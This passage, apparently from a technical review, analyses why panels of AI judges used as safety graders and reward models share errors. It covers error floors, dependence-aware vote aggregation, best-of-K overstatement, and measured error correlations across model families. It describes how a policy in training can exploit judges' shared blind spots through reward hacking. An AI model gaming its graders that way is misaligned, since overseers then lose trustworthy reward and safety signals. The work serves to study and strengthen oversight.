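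For judges that are 80 per cent accurate, Φ⁻¹(0.2) is −0.84. Turkmen and colleagues estimated an average latent correlation of 0.55 for 12 models on true-or-false medical questions, which gives a √ρ of 0.74. With these values, the floor is Φ(−1.13), or about 13 per cent.

| Accuracy of each judge | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.55 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 16.9% | 24.0% | 27.9% |
| 80% | 6.2% | 12.8% | 17.3% |
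| 90% | 1.0% | 4.2% | 7.6% |

Small panels get much of the available benefit. In the same model, with 80 per cent accuracy and ρ = 0.55, a majority vote of three judges is wrong about 16.6 per cent of the time, and a majority vote of five about 15.3 per cent. If the judges were independent, the error rates would be 10.4 and 5.8 per cent.

The theorem assumes that both labels are equally common, all judges have the same accuracy, every pair of judges has the same latent correlation, and errors do not depend on the true label. Under these assumptions, the only useful information in the votes is how many judges are on each side, so majority vote is the best rule and no other rule can get below the floor. Real panels may break any of these assumptions, and safety judges often break the last one, as the previous section noted.

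The latent correlation is higher than the correlation of the errors themselves, because reducing a hidden score to "right" or "wrong" discards information. At 80 per cent accuracy, a latent correlation of 0.55 corresponds to an error correlation of only about 0.33. The formula for the effective number of votes uses the error correlation, which gives a ceiling of 3, while the formula for the error floor uses the latent correlation. Putting 0.33 into the floor formula would give 7 per cent, little more than half the correct value.

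Chen shows the size of this mistake on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems on which 67 models had an average latent correlation of 0.78 and an error correlation of 0.53. A copula wrongly set to the error correlation predicted that all 67 models would fail on 0.16 per cent of problems, while one set to the latent correlation predicted 2.1 per cent. All 67 actually failed on 5.2 per cent (17 of 330 problems).

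The remaining gap suggests that the copula itself underestimates unanimous failure. Giving every pair of models its own correlation raised the prediction only to 2.3 per cent, and a different copula that makes joint failures more common raised it to 2.6 per cent. Chen attributes the excess to a group of problems that every model gets wrong, which pairwise statistics cannot represent. Turkmen and colleagues found that their copula closely matched the number of models that erred together on the medical questions, but they had 12 models, and Chen finds that the gap widens as the pool grows. The observed rate also rests on only 17 failures, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate runs from 3.0 to 8.1 per cent. Both studies tested models on questions with known answers. If safety judges behave the same way, the copula will underestimate how often all the judges on a panel err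 together, and those are the errors the panel is least able to notice.

### When the pattern of agreement carries information

Dependence between judges can help identify unsafe outputs if it differs between safe and unsafe ones. For example, two judges who each flag half of the safe outputs and half of the unsafe ones are useless alone. But if they always agree on safe outputs and always disagree on unsafe ones, comparing their verdicts classifies every output correctly. A rule that assumes independence uses only each judge's own error rates, so it does no better than chance here.

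Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, study this possibility with a family of models that physicists use to describe magnets. Let J_i be 1 if judge i flags an output and 0 if it passes it. For outputs with a given true label, the probability of a set of votes is proportional to

exp(Σ h_i J_i + Σ W_ij J_i J_j),

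where the second sum runs over pairs of judges. The number h_i governs how readily judge i flags. The coupling W_ij is positive if judges i and j flag together more often than their separate tendencies would produce, and negative if they do so less often. Applying Bayes' rule gives the log-odds that the output is unsafe:

constant + Σ Δh_i J_i + Σ ΔW_ij J_i J_j,

where Δ means the value for unsafe outputs minus the value for safe ones. If the couplings are the same for both labels, the last sum disappears and the best rule is a weighted vote, though usually with different weights from those that an independence assumption would give. If the couplings differ, the best rule also has to consider which pairs of judges flagged together.

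The main result is a separation theorem, which shows that even when every judge is better than chance, the independence rule can keep making a fixed share of errors however large the panel, while the error of the best rule falls to zero. Suppose that 16 per cent of a very large panel flag a typical safe output. Nine out of ten unsafe outputs draw flags from 98 per cent of the judges, but the tenth draws flags from only 2 per cent, because something in it misleads the other judges. The independence rule treats fewer flags as stronger evidence of safety, so it always passes the tenth output. A rule that models the dependence can flag it, because 2 per cent is too few flags for a safe output.

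Practical panels are probably too small to use this clue. With ten judges and the same rates, about 8 per cent of unsafe outputs would get no flags, compared with at least 17 per cent of safe ones, so a unanimous pass would still be evidence that an output is safe. The theorem proves that the votes can contain enough information to correct a shared error, but it does not show that a panel of three or five is large enough to provide it.

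A further theorem covers judges affected by the same hidden factor, such as the difficulty of the item. Here even the best rule keeps some error as the panel grows, and the independence rule can remain worse by a fixed amount. The independence rule also becomes overconfident because it counts each new vote as fresh evidence. The probability it assigns to its verdict approaches 100 per cent, while the true probability settles at a lower value. A developer who used these probabilities as rewards would therefore overstate how reliable the panel's verdicts are.

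Dependence between judges can distort the result from a small panel too. Balasubramanian and colleagues construct three judges, two of them closely linked, and a pattern of votes for which the independence rule gives one label a probability of 96.8 per cent when the correct probability is 3.8 per cent. This pattern occurs on only about one item in 400. Over all eight patterns, their figures imply that the independence rule is wrong on 16.2 per cent of items and the best rule on 13.8 per cent. The example is also artificial, because the two linked judges are usually wrong.

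Fitting these models requires many votes, but not the correct labels. The procedure extends Dawid and Skene's by also estimating the couplings, using the other judges' votes to predict each judge's vote. For ten judges, a model with separate couplings for each label has 111 parameters to estimate, a model with common couplings has 66, and an independence model has 21.

Balasubramanian and colleagues tested the method with ten judges from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek on three tasks. The judges decided whether a passage answered a question, whether an online comment was toxic and whether a summary was accurate.

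| Task | Items used for fitting | Simple majority | Weighted vote assuming independence | Ising, common couplings | Ising, separate couplings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 2,500 | 80.4% | 82.0% | 89.9% | 91.2% |
| Toxicity | 3,000 | 69.5% | 69.4% | 78.0% | 79.2% |
| Summaries | 1,000 | 56.1% | 73.7% | 80.6% | 80.1% |

The toxicity task is the closest to a safety judgement, and a poster by Balasubramanian and colleagues describes it as content safety classification. People, not AI models, wrote the comments, and a comment counted as toxic if at least half of its human raters called it toxic. The researchers drew equal numbers of comments from each quarter of the scale of rater agreement, so the raters had been fairly divided on half of the comments. This probably helps explain the low accuracies.

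Most of the improvement comes from modelling dependence at all. On toxicity, this adds 8.6 percentage points to the weighted vote, and separate couplings add only 1.2 more. Separate couplings did not help on the summaries, even though the couplings were 3.75 times as strong on good summaries as on bad ones, which is the kind of difference the separation theorem relies on. A thousand items may be too few to estimate 111 numbers well. The comparison also has no single-judge baseline, and the researchers tuned the settings by hand for the best performance, which may make the more complicated models look better than they are.

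The couplings, like the best threshold, can shift as the policy's outputs change during training, so a developer would have to keep refitting the model.

### The part of the error that scores cannot reveal

Developers often treat disagreement among judges as a warning sign. Afrin and Shihab work out what it measures. They first put all judges on a common scale and then write judge j's score for an output as

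quality + offset_j + c + u_j.

The offset is a judge's constant leniency or harshness on a prompt. It does not change which of several answers to that prompt ranks first, and the advantage formula from the first section subtracts it. The shared error c and the judge's own error u_j both vary from output to output. If these errors are independent of one another, and u_j has the same variance for every judge, then for k judges with equal offsets

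variance of the panel's mean error = Var(c) + Var(u) / k,

average disagreement = Var(u) · (k − 1) / k.

Disagreement here is the average squared distance between the judges' scores and their mean. The shared error c does not affect it, because c shifts every score and the mean by the same amount.

A developer who chooses the panel whose judges disagree less can end up with the less accurate one. For example, suppose two panels each have five judges, and each judge's error has a total variance of 1. In the first panel, 0.8 of that variance is shared and 0.2 is the judge's own, so disagreement is only 0.16 but the mean error has a variance of 0.84. In the second, 0.1 is shared and 0.9 is the judge's own, so disagreement is 0.72 but the variance of the mean error is 0.28, a third of the first panel's.

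Changing the combining rule does not remove c. If every judge overrates an output by two points, the mean, the median and the minimum all rise by two points.

More data from the same judges will not expose the shared error either, as Afrin and Shihab prove. Let h be any quantity that varies between outputs and averages zero. Adding h to the true quality of every output and subtracting it from the shared error changes both. But each judge's score is the sum of the two, so every score stays the same, and so does every statistic computed from the scores.

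Suppose five judges consistently give polite refusals a 9 and careful answers a 6. The refusals may be three points better, or the answers may be just as good and the judges may share a three-point bias towards refusing. No number of additional scores of this kind would show which explanation is correct.

Methods that estimate judges' accuracy from unlabelled votes avoid this problem only by assuming that the judges are independent or that they depend on each other in a particular way, or by making some other assumption. If the assumption is wrong, the estimates can be wrong too, as they were for the two identical judges in the previous section.

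Without such an assumption, the developer needs an outside measure of quality, which Afrin and Shihab call an anchor. A stronger model can serve as the anchor, but its own mistakes distort the estimate. When the anchor overrates an output by one point, every judge appears to underrate that output by one point, which looks like a shared error. In one simulation, the panel's mean error had a true variance of 0.625. Measuring against an anchor with an error variance of 1 gave an estimate of 1.626, while comparing the judges with two anchors gave 0.623.

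That correction requires the two anchors' errors to be independent of each other and of the judges' errors. An anchor that shares the panel's bias hides the problem. Afrin and Shihab therefore recommend anchors that work in different ways, such as an exact checking program and a separate judge, rather than two similar language models. For safety judgements, at least one anchor will usually have to be a set of careful human labels.

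### What disagreement can prove

The rate at which two judges disagree limits how accurate they can both be, even if nobody knows which outputs are safe. When they give opposite verdicts on whether an output is safe, exactly one of them is wrong. If they disagree on 30 of 100 outputs, they have made at least 30 errors between them, so at least one judge has made 15 or more and is at most 85 per cent accurate.

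*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) turns this reasoning into a general test. The user sets a standard, such as a minimum accuracy on every label. The test considers every possible split of the items among the true labels and checks whether all the judges could meet the standard. The alarm sounds if no split would let them all meet it. It produces no false positives, provided that the items have correct answers.

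Corrada-Emmanuel's example has 25 comparisons from MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions with answers by different chatbots. For each comparison, a grader chooses answer A, answer B or a tie. One grader was GPT-4 and the other was the group of people who created the benchmark. GPT-4 chose A 5 times, B 10 times and a tie 10 times. The humans chose A 4 times, B 18 times and a tie 3 times.

Suppose the standard is 70 per cent accuracy on each of the three labels. The human graders chose A only 4 times, so they can meet it only if A is correct for at most 5 comparisons. By the same reasoning, their 3 ties allow at most 4 true ties, and GPT-4's 10 choices of B allow at most 14 comparisons where B is correct. These limits add up to 23, but there are 25 comparisons, so at least one grader must fall short.

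Corrada-Emmanuel reports that the alarm already sounds at a standard of 50 per cent, but the published counts do not support this. Both graders chose A on 3 comparisons and a tie on another 3. If those grades were correct and B was the correct label for the other 19, GPT-4 would be right on 10 of the 19 and the human graders on 18, so both would exceed 50 per cent on every label. But measured against the votes of human experts, GPT-4 was right on only 1 of the 4 comparisons where A was better, and the human graders were right on only 1 of the 7 ties. Both therefore failed the 50 per cent standard, but their disagreement was not enough to prove it.

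The alarm also does not identify which judge is wrong, and it never goes off when the judges agree on a mistake. An alarm can justify a closer look at the panel, but the absence of one is no evidence that the panel is sound.

### Choosing the best of K outputs

Errors matter more when a system selects outputs by their scores. In best-of-K selection, a developer draws K candidate outputs and keeps the one with the highest panel score. The winner is likely to be good, but it is also likely to be an output that the panel overrates. Let v be the variance of the panel's mean error. Afrin and Shihab prove that the expected overstatement, the amount by which the winner's score exceeds its true quality, is at most

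√(2v log K),

plus the panel's average offset for the prompt. The logarithm is the natural one.

The overstatement cannot be larger than the largest error among the K candidates, so the proof puts a limit on that error. For any positive number λ, the exponential of λ times the largest error is at most the sum of the corresponding exponentials for all K candidates. If extreme errors are no more likely than under a normal distribution with variance v, each of these exponentials averages at most exp(λ²v/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by λ shows that the expected largest error is at most

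(log K) / λ + λv / 2.

This is smallest when λ = √(2 log K / v), which gives the bound.

The table below applies it to judges whose individual errors have a variance of 1.

| Panel | v | Bound for K = 32 | Bound for K = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 1 | 2.63 | 3.72 |
| Five judges, correlation 0.5 | 0.6 | 2.04 | 2.88 |
| Unlimited judges, correlation 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.86 | 2.63 |
| Five judges, correlation 0.2 | 0.36 | 1.58 | 2.23 |
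| Five independent judges | 0.2 | 1.18 | 1.67 |

Five independent judges cut the bound for K = 32 by more than half, but five judges with a correlation of 0.5 cut it by less than a quarter. Reducing that correlation to 0.2 helps more than adding an unlimited number of judges. Searching over more candidates also cancels the benefit of a panel. An unlimited number of judges with a correlation of 0.5 has the same bound at 1,024 candidates as one judge at 32.

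These numbers are upper bounds, and the actual overstatement is usually smaller. Afrin and Shihab simulated normally distributed errors for 120 combinations of panel size, correlation and K. The largest error reached at most 79 per cent of its bound, and the winner's overstatement at most 56 per cent. They also prove that the average quality lost by not picking the truly best candidate is at most 2√(2v log K). In the simulations, this loss never exceeded 12 per cent of its bound.

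The condition on extreme errors matters a great deal for reward hacking. Suppose a panel scores 99.9 per cent of outputs correctly and overrates the rest by 10 points. The variance is only about 0.1, so the formula would limit the overstatement to about 1.2 points with K = 1,000 candidates. But there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one of the candidates triggers the error, so the expected largest error is about 6.3 points. Some mathematics judges make this kind of error when they accept a lone "{" as a correct answer. Afrin and Shihab's other version of the bound, for scores on a limited scale, avoids the condition, but in their test on mathematics problems it would have needed roughly 100,000 pairs of outputs to be informative.

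The bound also covers a search that uses earlier scores to decide what to try next, if two conditions are met. The condition on the errors must hold for each new candidate given everything that came before, and the panel must not, on average, overrate the candidates that the search now proposes. Reinforcement learning can violate the second condition by making outputs that the panel overrates more common, which raises the average error on new outputs. Afrin and Shihab state that their guarantee does not cover training in which the policy and its graders change together. When a developer retrains the judges on the policy's latest outputs, the judges' errors change too, and a variance measured before training no longer limits how far the reward can drift from the true quality.

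## Measurements of how often AI judges make the same mistakes

The formulas in the previous section use the correlation between judges' errors. Researchers measure it by giving several models the same items, comparing each verdict with a human label or an answer key, and checking whether the models tend to be wrong on the same items. Only a few researchers have used anything close to safety judgements.

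### Nine judges worth about two votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. The task was language inference, in which a judge reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The 1,000 items came from ChaosNLI, a dataset with 100 human labels per item. A judge counted as wrong if it disagreed with the most common human label.

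The mean error correlation over the 36 pairs of judges was 0.391, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent votes, compared with 1.96 for five judges. All nine were right on 290 items and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of items that all nine got wrong would have been less than one.

A majority vote was right on 72.0 per cent of items, compared with 71.8 per cent for the best judge, Qwen3-32B, and 67.5 per cent for the average judge. The panel therefore helps a developer who has no labels and might pick a poor judge, but it adds almost nothing for one who knows which judge is best. Kohli also simulated judges that had the same individual error patterns but voted independently. Their majority was right about 94 per cent of the time, 22 points more than the real panel.

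Some items are hard for everyone, so the simulation grouped items into three levels of difficulty, but this explained only 6.8 per cent of the shortfall. Difficulty was measured by how much the human annotators disagreed, so shared errors on items that are easy for people but hard for language models would still count as unexplained correlation.

The nine judges agreed unanimously on 319 items, and 90.9 per cent of those verdicts were right. The figure would be above 99.9 per cent if the judges' errors were independent. If a developer kept only the unanimous labels from this panel for training, about one in eleven would still be wrong.

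More sophisticated combining rules recovered little of the lost accuracy. Weighting judges by their measured accuracy gave 72.2 per cent, and Dawid and Skene's method gave 70.7 per cent, which was lower than a simple majority vote. Across four datasets, neither rule closed more than 11 per cent of the gap. Weights based on the correlations closed 21 per cent on one dataset but did worse than a majority vote on another. Kohli concludes that no weighting scheme can overcome the correlation. The experiments don't support so broad a conclusion, because they did not include rules like the Ising models of the previous section, which added more than eight points on toxicity by modelling dependence.

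The pattern held on three more datasets, each with 1,000 items:

| Task | Error correlation | Effective votes | Panel | Best judge | Shortfall from independent voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language inference, first set | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 22.0 points |
| Language inference, second set | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 14.0 points |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 7.6 points |
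| Choosing the better chatbot response | 0.440 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 6.8 points |

The last row comes from RewardBench, a test for models that grade responses. It is the closest row to the preference labels that developers use in training. RewardBench has a safety category, but the figures combine it with the other categories.

Changing the prompt or the sampling did not make the judges more independent. On the first dataset, the panel had between 2.15 and 2.18 effective votes with new wording, a reversed order of labels or more random sampling. Asking the judges to reason step by step reduced the effective votes to 1.94 and the panel's accuracy to 69.2 per cent.

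Kohli estimates that human panels were worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes on the three ChaosNLI datasets, roughly twice as many as the AI panel. Kohli simulated the human panels by drawing ten labels at random from each item's 100. The simulation does not track individual annotators across items, so it cannot show how strongly their errors are correlated. The comparison also slightly favours the humans, because their labels helped define the right answer.

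Other researchers have also found that a majority vote seldom beats the best model on the panel. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026) tested panels of three models on three question sets, and the majority beat the strongest model in 10.0, 4.7 and 0.6 per cent of panels respectively. Across all 455 possible trios of 15 models, Chen found that the majority was on average 10 points less accurate than the best model in the trio on hard questions and 2 points less accurate on easier ones. In both studies the models differed in quality, so two weak models could outvote a strong one. When Chen used three different models of similar accuracy, they did better than repeated samples from the single best model, by 2.7 points on average.

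A panel with a low effective number of votes can still be useful. *SynthAVE* (2026) used a panel of 21 combinations of models and prompts to judge product data for online shops. Its effective number of votes was only 2.6, but the panel was more accurate than any of its members.

### Shared wrong answers and capability

When a question has more than two possible answers, two models can both be wrong without agreeing. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer, using multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards. On Helm, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong agreed 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On a HuggingFace leaderboard with 349 models, they agreed 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent by chance.

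More accurate models shared more of their wrong answers. The regression results for Helm imply that two models one standard deviation above average accuracy agreed 13.5 points more often than two average models. Having the same developer added only 2.2 points. On HuggingFace, the same difference in accuracy added 5.0 points, a shared developer 6.6 and a shared base architecture 7.6. One pair on Helm, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, agreed on 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. Judges from different vendors can therefore make very similar mistakes.

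Kim and colleagues then used one model as the judge and graded the others against its answers. A model gained credit when it made the same mistake as the judge and lost credit when it was right and the judge was wrong. Judges therefore overrated models weaker than themselves and underrated stronger ones. In reinforcement learning, this kind of grading would reward a policy for copying the judge's mistakes and penalise it for correcting them.

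Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a related bias in judges that read free-text answers. They measured the similarity of two models as

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance),

where the chance level is that of two independent models with the same accuracies. Two independent judges who are each 90 per cent accurate on yes-or-no questions agree 82 per cent of the time, because both are right on 81 per cent and both wrong on 1 per cent. If they actually agree 91 per cent of the time, κ is 0.09/0.18 = 0.5. For equally accurate judges with two labels, κ equals the error correlation. For multiple-choice questions, the measure counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and takes account of the probability each model gives to every option.

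Nine judges graded answers from 39 models without an answer key, and each gave higher scores to models more similar to itself. The correlation between score and similarity ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 after controlling for the graded model's accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B right 71 per cent of the time and Llama-3.1-70B right 67 per cent of the time, although the Llama model was ten points more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions. The bias extended to similar models from other families, so choosing a judge from a different developer does not reliably prevent it.

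Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group to see whether overlap rises with capability. Similarity was higher in the more accurate groups. The trend held within individual subjects, and question difficulty explained little of it. A flawed answer key could explain some of it, because accurate models would agree on questions where the key is wrong. The evidence also comes only from multiple-choice results for models released before 2025.

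Overlap between the judge's mistakes and the policy's may also matter. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on labels produced by smaller ones, using 15 language tasks. The larger model improved more when the two made different mistakes, and this relationship weakened but remained after they controlled for the difference in accuracy.

### When every model fails

When all the judges are wrong about an output, any rule that returns one of their verdicts is wrong too, so the rate at which this happens limits the accuracy of every vote, however weighted. Pairwise correlations do not reveal this rate, as the previous section noted, or the share of a panel's errors that are unanimous. Suppose two panels each have nine judges, every judge is wrong on 20 per cent of items, and every pair has an error correlation of 0.21.

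- In panel A, 5 per cent of items defeat every judge. On the rest, each judge errs independently 15.8 per cent of the time.
- In panel B, half the items are harder. Each judge errs independently on 38.4 per cent of the harder items and 1.6 per cent of the easier ones.

| | All nine judges wrong | Majority wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Panel A | 5.0% | 5.7% |
| Panel B | 0.01% | 11.7% |

Panel A's majority makes fewer errors, but the judges are unanimous in nearly nine tenths of them, so a developer can't detect those errors by looking for split votes. A developer can only find out which kind of panel they have by checking its judgements against a labelled sample.

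Real models resemble panel A on some tasks. Besides the 5.2 per cent of MATH-500 problems that all 67 models got wrong, Chen found that all 67 failed on 4.4 per cent of a harder set of mathematics problems, and that 18 models all failed on 5 of 63 programming problems. For each of 130 multiple-choice science questions, at least one of 52 models answered correctly. When Chen removed the answer options from 79 of these questions, there were 10 that no model answered correctly. With options to choose from, at least one of many models is likely to guess correctly.

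In Kohli's first task, all nine judges failed on the same 5.1 per cent of items, even though the task had only three labels. Safety verdicts also use a few fixed labels, and having so few may not prevent judges from all failing together.

### Two judges who accept the same false claim

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied the simplest panel, two judges who each decide whether a claim is true. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of false claims that they accept and ρ their error correlation on those claims. A correlation is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations, and the covariance is the probability that both err minus p₁p₂. Rearranging gives the rate of shared acceptance:

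P(both accept) = p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

The claim could be "this output is safe", in which case two judges who both accept a false claim have both missed an unsafe output. Suppose one judge misses 10 per cent of unsafe outputs and the other misses 5 per cent. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5 per cent. If their misses have a correlation of 0.3, the second term adds 0.3 × 0.300 × 0.218 = 2.0 per cent, for a total of about 2.5 per cent. Out of 1,000 unsafe outputs, about 25 would then pass both judges instead of 5. The weaker judge would catch only about half of the outputs that the better judge misses, instead of 90 per cent.

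Directly measuring how often two judges accept the same false claim requires labels, so Gorbett and colleagues derive a lower bound from pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If two judges both accept both claims, they have accepted the same false claim, even if nobody knows which one it is. The share of pairs on which this happens can't exceed the true rate.

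The bound misses cases in which both judges accept the false claim and reject the true one. In the researchers' example, both judges accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those they also accept the true claim. The bound detects only those 6 errors. The other 4 look exactly like correct answers, because the same verdicts would be correct if the other claim were the true one. A judge trained to answer such pairs consistently will rarely contradict itself, so the bound can approach zero while shared errors remain common.

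The experiments tested 15 open-weight models from five families on five datasets, including factual statements, reading questions and film reviews. Among the datasets with suitable pairs, shared errors were most common on three. On those three, 8 to 37 per cent of what two models both accepted was false, and the bound could certify 2 to 11 per cent. These figures are for the models' text outputs, after the researchers corrected for a general tendency to say yes.

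A further test used probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity instead of its text. One type of probe reduced shared acceptance from 13.3 to 9.1 per cent of false claims. In the formula, the product p₁p₂ fell from 9.3 to 5.4 per cent, while the correlation term fell only from 4.0 to 3.7 per cent, so the improvement came from greater accuracy and not from more independent errors.

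### Within and across model families

Developers often try to make a panel more independent by using models from different families. Errors are usually less correlated across families than within them, but the difference is often small:

| Source and task | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli, language inference | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Chen, easier mixed questions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, harder multiple choice | 0.40 | 0.38 |
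| *SynthAVE*, product data | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, first type of probe | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, second type of probe | 0.42 | 0.35 |

Kohli had only two same-family pairs, and the three most correlated pairs on that panel were all from different developers: Claude with Gemini, GPT-4o with Claude, and Mistral with DeepSeek. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found no clear family effect among 15 small models that estimated unknown quantities. Sampling one model several times is worse than combining different models, whether or not they come from the same family. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) reports a latent correlation close to 1 between repeated samples, so they are almost copies of the same vote.

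In Gorbett and colleagues' experiments, the lower error correlation between judges from different families hardly reduced how often both accepted the same false claim. The rate was 9.8 per cent for same-family pairs and 8.9 per cent for cross-family pairs with one type of probe, and 8.4 and 8.9 per cent with the other. According to the formula, shared acceptance also depends on each judge's error rate. If two judges each accept 20 per cent of false claims and their error correlation is 0.36, both accept 9.8 per cent. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers this to 8.2 per cent, but it rises to 9.5 per cent if the judge from the other family accepts 25 per cent of false claims instead of 20. In the experiments, models from single-member families were less accurate than average and appeared only in cross-family pairs. Without these models, shared acceptance was about one percentage point lower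 in cross-family pairs than in same-family pairs with the first type of probe, and no lower with the second. Rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5 to 29 per cent, so a pair's measured error rates and overlap matter much more than its family labels.

### Contested labels

When judges appear to share an error, the label itself may be doubtful. Doubtful labels seem to explain some of the overlap, but not all of it. On the 179 of Kohli's items where at least 80 per cent of the annotators agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 independent votes. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* includes an audit that flagged 5.5 per cent of the answer key as possibly wrong. Removing those items changed the models' average shared error by only about 5 per cent.

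Doubtful labels are a bigger concern when judges rate quality. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared ordinary AI judges with Jev, a model that returns only a probability for each permitted answer. Three language models, from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, judged the items behind 84 of Jev's most confident errors in grading essays, dialogues and chatbot answers. Jev's different design did not produce different errors. The three models repeated its wrong verdict 96.0 per cent of the time, compared with the 50.3 per cent expected if errors were independent. For a second model of Jev's type, the figures were 86.5 and 47.9 per cent.

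However, among items that several people had rated, the raters had disagreed with one another on 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors. The judges may have shared a standard that was stricter than the raters' average but consistent with the written criteria. A shared mistake and a shared standard that the developer did not intend have the same effect on training, because the reward reflects either one. Clearer instructions might change a standard, but a real blind spot calls for another source of judgement.

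### Toxicity and safety data

The most direct measurement of shared mistakes on a task similar to safety judgement uses toxic comments. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) gave 32 AI judges 1,000 online comments, each with at least 50 human ratings. When measured against the human majority, the judges were equivalent to 1.68 independent votes, which corresponds to a mean error correlation of about 0.58. A different set of 32 judges was equivalent to 1.97 to 2.23 independent votes on Kohli's three language tasks.

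Li and colleagues also compared the share of judges who called a comment toxic with the share of people who did. The 32 judges came about as close to the human share as one or two randomly chosen human raters would (1.49 on average). The sample had equal numbers of comments from five levels of toxicity, so many were borderline. If all the judges have a slightly higher or lower threshold for toxicity than people do, they will make the same mistakes on borderline comments, so they could share fewer mistakes on a more typical sample. The comments were written by people, and the judges did not have to consider a user's request or an agent's actions.

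*Structured Visual Narratives Undermine Safety Alignment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a study of attacks on models that read images, compared a majority vote of safety judges with human labels. On responses to harmful prompts, the vote had a false alarm rate of 10.0 per cent and a miss rate of 18.3 per cent. On responses to benign prompts, these rates rose to 23.4 and 42.2 per cent. People found 45 of the 1,435 benign-prompt responses harmful, while the judges flagged 352. The error rates imply that only about 26 of those flags were correct. The judges tended to flag harmless answers containing sensitive words and to miss harmful content presented as information. The responses came from only ten benign prompts, so the exact rates may not generalise, but the majority vote did not remove errors of the kind that cause over-refusal.

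A single correlation can also hide a difference between false alarms and missed problems. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* measured error correlations separately for good and bad cases, in tasks that included code review, and found that they can differ for the same pair of models. A safety panel's judges might have fairly independent false alarms and still miss the same dangerous outputs, so a developer needs to measure both correlations.

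All these studies use fixed items, but a policy in training changes which outputs the judges see and may learn to exploit their errors. Results on adversarial prompts, which are designed to draw harmful output from a model, suggest how much a change in the outputs can matter. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested safety judges on 6,442 human-verified samples from such attacks and found them on average only slightly better than chance. It measured the judges' accuracy, not how often their errors overlap, but Gorbett and colleagues' formula links the two. If two judges each miss 40 per cent of unsafe outputs, both miss 16 per cent if their errors are independent and 23 per cent if their errors have a correlation of 0.3.

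## Tests of how to choose the judges and the combining rule

Suppose a developer has m candidate judges but can call only k of them on each output. The developer wants the k judges whose verdicts, combined in the best possible way, are wrong least often. There are 792 ways to choose five judges from 12 candidates and about 1.25 billion ways to choose five from 174, which is too many to test. The usual shortcut, called top-k, is to take the k judges with the highest individual accuracy.

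### When the most accurate judges make the best panel

Turkmen and colleagues prove that top-k gives the best panel if the judges err independently, each is right more than half the time, and each is equally accurate on both labels. If a judge is right 90 per cent of the time, reversing a random quarter of its verdicts makes it right 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 70 per cent of the time, and its errors are still independent of the other judges' errors. A panel with the 90 per cent judge can therefore reproduce the results of the same panel with a 70 per cent judge in its place, so it can't do worse.

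This argument fails when errors overlap, because a weaker judge may be right on outputs that the rest of the panel gets wrong. Suppose three judges are each right 80 per cent of the time but always make the same mistakes, so their majority is also right 80 per cent of the time. Replacing two of them with independent judges that are each right 75 per cent of the time raises the majority's accuracy to 86 per cent.

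Turkmen and colleagues give a real example, a true-or-false question about transport in nerve cells. Four models from different developers, 72 per cent accurate on average, voted for the right answer, while a panel of GPT models that were 81 per cent accurate on average voted for the wrong one.

### Adding one judge at a time

Turkmen and colleagues account for overlap between judges by building the panel greedily, adding at each step the judge that contributes the most new information. They measure information as mutual information, the average amount by which the votes reduce uncertainty about the true label. If half of all outputs are unsafe, the uncertainty before any vote is 1 bit. A judge that is right 80 per cent of the time reduces it to 0.722 bits, so its verdict provides 0.278 bits of information.

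Let Y be the true label, X_j the candidate's verdict and X_S the verdicts of the judges already chosen. E_j and E_S record which of these verdicts are wrong. If the pattern of errors does not depend on the true label, the gain from adding judge j is

gain = I(Y; X_j) − I(X_j; X_S) + I(E_j; E_S),

where I is the mutual information between two quantities. The first term is what the candidate's verdict is worth alone. The second subtracts its overlap with the panel's verdicts. But accurate judges also agree because they are both right, so this subtracts too much, and the third term corrects for it.

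Suppose the panel so far consists of judge A, which is right 80 per cent of the time. For four possible second judges, the formula gives these values in bits:

| Candidate | Worth alone | Overlap in verdicts | Overlap in errors | Gain | Gain without the last term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
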